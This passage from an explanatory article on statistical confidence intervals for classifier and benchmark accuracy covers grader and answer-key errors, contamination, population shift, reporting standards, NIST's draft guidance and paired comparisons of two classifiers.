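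A corrected accuracy above 100% or below 0% is another warning sign, and replacing it with 100% or 0% hides the problem. The formula gives a result above 100% whenever the observed rate is higher than the estimated Se. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies were above 100%, and 28 of their intervals lay entirely above 100%. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labels for estimating specificity on one dataset, and three of the four corrected rates there were negative.

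More human checks make Se and Sp more precise, but only for answers like the ones checked. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) makes this point about a corrected difference whose interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 points. A larger sample would narrow the interval, but the result would still depend on the assumption that the error rates carry over to the new answers.

The correction is needed even when the grader agrees closely with humans. Dorner and colleagues showed that a grader with 90% agreement can still be biased by 10 points in either direction. A weak model that grades by its own answers ranks stronger models in reverse if they get right everything it does, because it marks each additional correct answer wrong. Arawjo simulated comparisons between two equally good systems, testing the raw scores at the 5% level. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and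 researchers usually call a value of 0.81 "almost perfect". Even at that value, the tests could find a false difference about 37% of the time.

All these methods treat the human mark as correct. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* suggests reporting agreement rates instead of accuracy where experts reasonably disagree.

### Errors in the answer key

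Wrong answer keys have the same effect as a fallible grader. If 5% of the keys are wrong and no wrong answer happens to match one, Se is 0.95 and Sp is 1, so a classifier with 95% accuracy scores about 90%. Almost half of its apparent errors are errors in the key. At 60% accuracy, the same keys lower the score by only 3 points, so wrong keys affect the most accurate classifiers most.

Reference answers can be wrong for different reasons. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) found some that used a hemoglobin value where albumin was needed, some computed by code that counted one part of a coma score twice, and some given for questions that the patient's record couldn't answer.

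*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) used the answers of 114 models to find errors in seven benchmarks. The method flags an item if stronger models are less likely than weaker ones to match the answer key. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. The overall rate lies between these two figures, so at least about 3% of all items are probably faulty.

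Wrong labels can shift scores by more than many of the gaps on leaderboards. In *From Small to Large* (2026), a language model checked the answer keys of 612 medical questions, mostly ones that leading models had missed or disagreed on. A second reviewer tried to defend each key the model rejected, and agreed that 125 were faulty. Removing those questions raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points and changed the ranking only by breaking one tie. Clinicians had not yet reviewed the rejected keys. An audit that looks mainly at missed questions also tends to overlook wrong keys that the models happen to match, so it mostly finds errors that lower scores.

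Audits that check only suspicious items can't give an error rate for a whole benchmark. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half the models chose the same answer and the key disagreed. The key was wrong in 23.8% of those checked and right in 65.4%, but neither figure applies to the other questions. *MMLongBench-Doc-V2* (2026) is a corrected benchmark of questions about long documents. Its corrections also came from suspicious items, so they don't give an overall error rate.

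Checking a random sample of labels gives an estimate of the label error rate, with an ordinary binomial interval. If an expert checks 200 random items and finds six wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 1.4% to 6.4%. The result still depends on the auditor's standards. In an audit of human preferences between chatbot replies, reported in *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), one language model confirmed 191 label errors, at least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38.

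### Test items seen in training

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) defines benchmark contamination as overlap between a model's training data and the benchmark, which lets the model answer some items from memory. Suppose a language model has memorized 10% of the items and gets 70% of new ones right. Its expected score is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.70 = 73%. With 10,000 items the margin is 0.9 points, so an interval around that score excludes the model's 70% accuracy on new items.

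The count can still be binomial, and 73% is a correct measure of benchmark accuracy on those items. The error is using it to estimate generalized accuracy. If the tester knows which items the model has seen, the bound can be computed from the unseen items alone, provided that the seen ones were not unusually easy or hard. Usually nobody outside the developer knows, so the safest test uses items written after the training data was collected or items that have never been public. A drop in accuracy on new items isn't proof of contamination, because the new items may be harder.

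### A test population that differs from use

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) measured such a drop with a new 10,000-image test set, built by closely following the original procedure. Existing classifiers were 11 to 14 points less accurate on the new set. At 75% accuracy, the 95% margin is 0.4 points on the original 50,000 images and about 0.9 points on the new set, so a drop of 11 points is more than 20 standard errors. The classifiers ranked in almost the same order on both sets, which is evidence against reuse of the old test set as the main cause.

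The result depended heavily on how the new images were chosen. Recht and colleagues had asked online workers which photographs fit each category, then matched the new images to the old ones by how often workers selected them. When they instead took the images that workers selected most often, average accuracy was about two points higher than on the original set. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, attributed most of the accuracy drop on the matched images to the matching itself. Each image had only a few workers' votes, so some unclear photographs got a high selection rate by luck and entered the new set. After correcting for this, they estimated that only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. With or without this correction, a binomial interval on the old images did not indicate how large the change would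 be.

Reweighting can correct for a changed population if the tester knows each group's new share of the inputs and accuracy within each group stays the same. Suppose a spam filter gets 760 of 800 English messages right (95%) and 150 of 200 Spanish ones (75%). Its overall score is 91%, with a margin of 1.8 points. If half the messages in use are Spanish, the expected accuracy is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 75 = 85%. The margin grows to 3.1 points because the 200 Spanish messages now count for half of the estimate. The tester needs only the share of each language in use, which is much easier to find than the right label for every message.

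The same method works for precision when the share of positives changes. In the earlier example, BERT found 88.5% of the suggestions in a software forum and wrongly marked 5.9% of the other posts as suggestions. Its precision was 63.6% when about one post in ten was a suggestion. If one post in fifty is a suggestion and those two rates stay the same, precision falls to about 23%.

Reweighting can't help with inputs the test didn't include. If a fifth of the messages are in Portuguese and the filter's accuracy on the rest is 85%, its overall accuracy could be anything from 68% to 88%. Reweighting also fails when accuracy changes within a group, for example because spammers learn to avoid the words the filter looks for. The ImageNet drop would have been hard to predict by reweighting, because the relevant groups were clear and unclear photographs, and even the workers' votes measured clarity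 poorly.

In those cases the tester has to label a new random sample of the inputs the classifier receives in use. The sample need not be large. If accuracy has fallen from 75% to 64%, 200 new inputs give a margin of about 7 points, and the interval would exclude 75% about nine times in ten.

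## Reporting the result

Suppose a buyer who requires at least 86% accuracy reads that a classifier is "90% accurate (±2.9)". This could describe a test in which the classifier got 360 of 400 messages right, because 1.96 standard errors for 400 independent trials is 2.9 points. But if 2.9 is a single standard error, it could also describe a test of about 107 messages. The buyer also can't tell that the messages came from only 40 authors, or whether the developer tried 20 versions and kept the best. Any of these facts could put the correct lower limit below 86%.

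### What to state

| What to state | What the reader can do with it |
|---|---|
| The target: new items, the same items or one input | Decide which sources of variation the interval should include |
| k and n as whole numbers | Recompute the interval with another method or level |
| The number of clusters and what defines them | Judge how far the effective sample size falls below n |
| The number of runs on each item | Check whether the tester pooled the runs |
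| The method, the level, and one side or two | Tell apart 71.7% and 68.3%, both valid lower limits for 18 out of 20 |
| How the developer chose the classifier, and how many versions ran on these items | Divide α by the number of versions |
| What ended the sampling | Decide whether an ordinary interval is valid |
| Who or what graded the answers, and how timeouts and refusals counted | Judge whether grading errors could shift the score |

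A reader can use these facts to catch mistakes. For example, the ordinary Wilson interval for 360 correct out of 400 is 86.7% to 92.6%. If a tester says the test examples came from 40 authors but gives exactly that interval, the tester ignored the clusters.

A file with one row per trial, listing the item, cluster, run and score, is even more useful because readers can use it to estimate the intraclass correlation and compare the classifier with another on the same items.

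For the 400 messages, a full statement might read as follows. The details of the sampling and labelling are invented to complete the example.

> The classifier labelled 360 of 400 messages correctly (90.0%). The two-sided 95% interval for its accuracy on messages by other authors is 85.0% to 93.4%, so the test does not show that accuracy is above the required 86%. The testers set the number of authors and messages in advance, then drew 40 authors at random from everyone who wrote to the service in March and ten messages at random from each, so every author counts equally. The interval is a Wilson interval adjusted for 40 clusters and an estimated intraclass correlation of 0.10 (design effect 1.9). The classifier ran once on each message. The developer fixed the version before the draw and tried no other version on these messages. Two people labelled each message without seeing the classifier's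 answer, and a third settled their 11 disagreements. The interval does not account for errors in the labels.

This statement leads the buyer to the opposite decision from "90% accurate (±2.9)", which implies a lower limit of 87.1%. It also specifies which accuracy was measured. Taking ten messages from every author measures accuracy for the average author, which could be quite different from accuracy on the average message if a few people write most of the messages.

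A results table has no room for all these details. Miller suggests listing the number of questions and clusters beside each score, with the standard error in parentheses. The score on the 400 messages would then appear as 90.0% (2.0%), 400 questions, 40 clusters, and the other details could go in a note.

### How evaluators report now

Few benchmark papers include any of this. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed 445 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, and found that 16.0% "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". A common claim based on this finding is that only 16% ran statistical tests. The paper itself later describes the finding as "any statistical testing", and the reviewers' summary mentions only statistical tests. A paper that compared models using error bars alone would count towards the 16%, so the share that ran a formal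 test may be lower.

The figure is also approximate. One reviewer coded most of the papers, and a second read a random 46 of them. Their agreement averaged 0.52 across all the review's questions, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review and anything after 2024.

Developers' reports have improved, but their error bars are often hard to interpret. Meta's 2024 report on its Llama 3 models included confidence intervals, which Miller called a notable exception. But Meta used the binomial formula even for F1 and other scores with partial credit, which tends to make the intervals too wide. Miller also says the intervals for reading-comprehension tests are probably too narrow because they ignore clusters.

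Arawjo's *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026) describes more recent practice. Scale AI reports model scores plus or minus a number, which is labeled only as a "range" on its full leaderboard. The research group Epoch AI identifies its error bars as standard errors in only two views of an interactive chart. Anthropic described some bars as "computed by bootstrap sampling within problems" but did not say whether they showed standard errors or confidence intervals, or at what confidence level. If Anthropic resampled the runs on each problem and kept the problems fixed, the bars describe accuracy on that benchmark's problems and leave out the variation between problems.

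METR, which estimates the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, was the only developer or evaluator Arawjo found that plotted labelled 95% intervals. Government evaluators have also plotted them. For example, a chart in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) has the caption "Error bars represent 95% confidence intervals". A reader would still need to know whether those intervals cover new tasks or only new runs of the same tasks.

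Evaluation software influences what people report. When Miller wrote in 2024, OpenAI's evals framework bootstrapped the standard error, while the `stderr()` function in Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework, computed it from the spread of the scores. According to Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), Inspect's `epochs` setting handles repeated runs correctly by averaging the runs on each question before computing the standard error.

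Both frameworks produce a standard error, which the user has to turn into an interval. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives a Wald interval, which can be inaccurate on a small test. A Wilson or Clopper-Pearson interval, computed from the k and n in the log, is safer in that case.

### NIST's draft guidance

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation released draft voluntary guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2), on January 30, 2026. NIST announced the draft in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until March 31. The draft has three parts: setting objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analyzing and reporting the results.

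The third part covers much of what a reader needs to check a bound. The trade publication Executive Gov reports that the draft recommends quantifying uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes other practices in it:

- Evaluators should recognize two sources of variation, the randomness in a model's answers and the choice of test items.
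- They should consider publishing item-level results as well as totals.
- Releasing transcripts of the model's answers is an emerging practice.
- Claims should carry suitable qualifications, since a statistical analysis may not account for things like the format of the prompt.

The Princeton researchers want the guidance to go further and recommend reporting how much each task's result varies between runs, because an agent that always fails the same tasks is easier to fix than one that fails unpredictably. They also want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the severity of failures. Neither an accuracy figure nor a binomial bound on it shows these, because both count a misplaced comma and a deleted database as one error each.

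NIST does not appear to have published a final version. In early December 2026, NIST's list of updates from the center didn't include one, but this is weak evidence because the list also omitted the draft's announcement. In July, *Best Practice* (2026), a guide for outside evaluators by a group of governments, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, still linked to the initial draft. The guide builds on NIST's draft but leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope.

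Two of the guide's recommendations still help with reporting. Evaluators who adjust prompts or scoring rules between runs should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. Readers need this record to count how many versions were tried. Evaluators who use automatic grading should check it against human judgments on a representative sample, and readers need the results of that check to correct for the grader's errors.

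### How readers misread intervals

**Mistaking a standard error for a 95% interval.** An error bar extending one standard error on each side of the measured accuracy contains the true accuracy about 68% of the time in a large test. Arawjo notes that people tend to read such bars as near-certain, and advises mentally doubling their width. In small tests the bars contain the true accuracy less often, and doubling them is not enough. If a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% attempts 20 items, a one-standard-error bar contains 90% only when the score is 17 or 18, which happens 48% of the time.

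Arawjo would report the standard error as a number but draw 95% intervals in charts. This is compatible with Miller's format for tables. Both tables and charts should have a label identifying which measure they show.

Two classifiers' accuracies can differ significantly even when their confidence intervals overlap. Suppose one classifier gets 900 of 1,000 items right and another gets 870 of a different 1,000. Their 95% Wilson intervals, 88.0% to 91.7% and 84.8% to 88.9%, overlap. But the 95% interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 5.8 points, which excludes zero, so the first classifier is significantly more accurate at the 5% level.

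The overlap misleads because independent errors partly cancel. If both scores have standard error s, their difference has standard error √2 · s, not 2s. When two 95% intervals just touch, the scores are 3.92s apart, or 2.77 standard errors of the difference. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large only about 0.6% of the time, which agrees with the figure Arawjo gives. With bars of one standard error, it is easy to make the opposite mistake and take a lack of overlap as evidence of a real difference. When those bars just touch, the scores are only 1.41 standard errors of the difference apart, and chance produces a gap at least that large about 16% of the time.

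Arawjo also proposes a chart, adapted from a 2014 study by Michael Correll and Michael Gleicher, that discourages such all-or-nothing readings. The 95% interval appears in solid color, which fades out towards the ends of the 99% and 99.9% intervals.

Treating a lower bound as the expected accuracy makes a classifier look worse than it probably is. If it gets 18 out of 20 answers right, the 95% lower bound is 71.7%, but the best single estimate is about 90%. A manager who plans for 28% of answers to be wrong will probably hire too many people to correct them.

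Ranking classifiers by their lower bounds causes a similar problem, because it favors classifiers tested on more examples. A classifier that gets 160 out of 200 right has an observed accuracy of 80%, but its lower bound is about 75%, higher than the bound for 18 out of 20. That ranking makes sense for a buyer who needs a guaranteed minimum now, but it doesn't show which classifier is more accurate.

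### Comparing two classifiers on the same items

When two classifiers classify the same items, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Both tend to get the easy items right and the hard ones wrong, so an easy sample raises both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared variation by analyzing the difference on each item.

Let dᵢ be the first classifier's score on item i minus the second's, and d̄ the average difference. Miller's paired standard error is

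SE = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n(n − 1)) )

Suppose classifiers A and B both attempt the same 500 independent items, with these results:

| | B right | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A right | 405 | 35 |
| A wrong | 15 | 45 |

A scores 88% and B scores 84%, so d̄ is 0.04. The difference is +1 on 35 items, −1 on 15 and 0 on the other 450. The sum of squares is

35 · 0.96² + 15 · 1.04² + 450 · 0.04² = 49.2

Dividing by 500 × 499 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 1.4 points.

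| Analysis | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for A − B |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired | 2.2 points | −0.3 to 8.3 points |
| Paired | 1.4 points | 1.2 to 6.8 points |

Only the paired analysis shows that A is better. The separate 95% intervals for A and B overlap by about two points.

If the tester has only each classifier's standard error and the correlation r between their scores, the same result comes from

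SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r · SE_A · SE_B)

Here the correlation r is 0.59. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for frontier models on popular benchmarks. When two classifiers have equal standard errors, pairing reduces the standard error of the difference as much as multiplying the number of items by 1/(1 − r), which is 1.4 at r = 0.3 and 3.3 at r = 0.7. Miller therefore recommends publishing the paired difference, its standard error, its interval and the correlation. Readers can't do this analysis from a leaderboard that gives only total scores.

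For right-or-wrong scores, McNemar's exact test uses the binomial distribution directly. The 450 items on which A and B agree favor neither, so the test uses only the other 50. If the two classifiers were equally accurate, each of these 50 items would be equally likely to favor A or B, and the number favoring A would follow a binomial distribution with n = 50 and p = ½. A split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would then happen 0.7% of the time. This test is better when there are few disagreements, because the paired standard error relies on a normal approximation.

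Pairing doesn't correct for clustering, repeated runs or multiple comparisons. If the items come in clusters, the tester has to add up the differences within each cluster and then square the sums, as with a single classifier's clustered standard error. If there are several runs per item, each dᵢ is a difference between item averages. A developer who compares many pairs still has to divide α among the comparisons.

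### Choosing the interval

In the table, "too narrow" means the interval misses the true accuracy more often than its stated level allows. If several rows apply to one test, the tester has to combine their remedies. For example, for the best of 20 versions tested on messages from 40 authors, the tester would compute the clustered interval with α divided by 20.

| How the tester gathered the trials | Valid interval | Error from ignoring it |
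|---|---|---|
| Random independent items, one run each, number fixed in advance | Clopper-Pearson for a guaranteed minimum, Wilson or Jeffreys for typical uncertainty | The Wald interval is too narrow, and its lower limit is usually too high for accurate classifiers |
| The same, with every answer right | Lower bound of α^(1/n) | Wald and bootstrap intervals have zero width |
| Partial credit for some answers | Standard error of the mean score, or Hoeffding's inequality | The binomial formula is too wide |
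| Fixed benchmark, claim about those items only | Variance between runs on each item | The binomial interval is too wide |
| Random part of a fixed benchmark, deterministic classifier | Hypergeometric bound | The binomial interval is too wide |
| Items in clusters, claim about new clusters | Clustered standard error, effective sample size or cluster bootstrap | Too narrow |
| All items from one cluster | Design effect from other data, or a claim about that cluster only | Too narrow by an unknown amount |
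| Several runs per item, claim about new items | Variance of the item averages | The pooled interval is too narrow |
| Best of several versions on the same items | α divided by the number of versions, or a fresh test set | The lower bound is too high |
| Cross-validation | Nested cross-validation, or an exact bound from a separate test set | Usually too narrow |
| Stopping when the score looks good | Planned checks that share α, or a confidence sequence | Too narrow, and the reported score tends to be too high |
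| Fallible grader | PPI++ or the Rogan-Gladen correction, with human marks on a random sample | The interval is centered too high or too low |
| Test items that differ from those in use | Reweighting by known groups, or a new labelled sample | The interval is centered too high or too low |
| Two classifiers on the same items | Interval for the paired difference | The unpaired interval is usually too wide |
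| Noisy copies of one input, some discarded | Bounds on shares of all the copies drawn | The certified radius can be too large |
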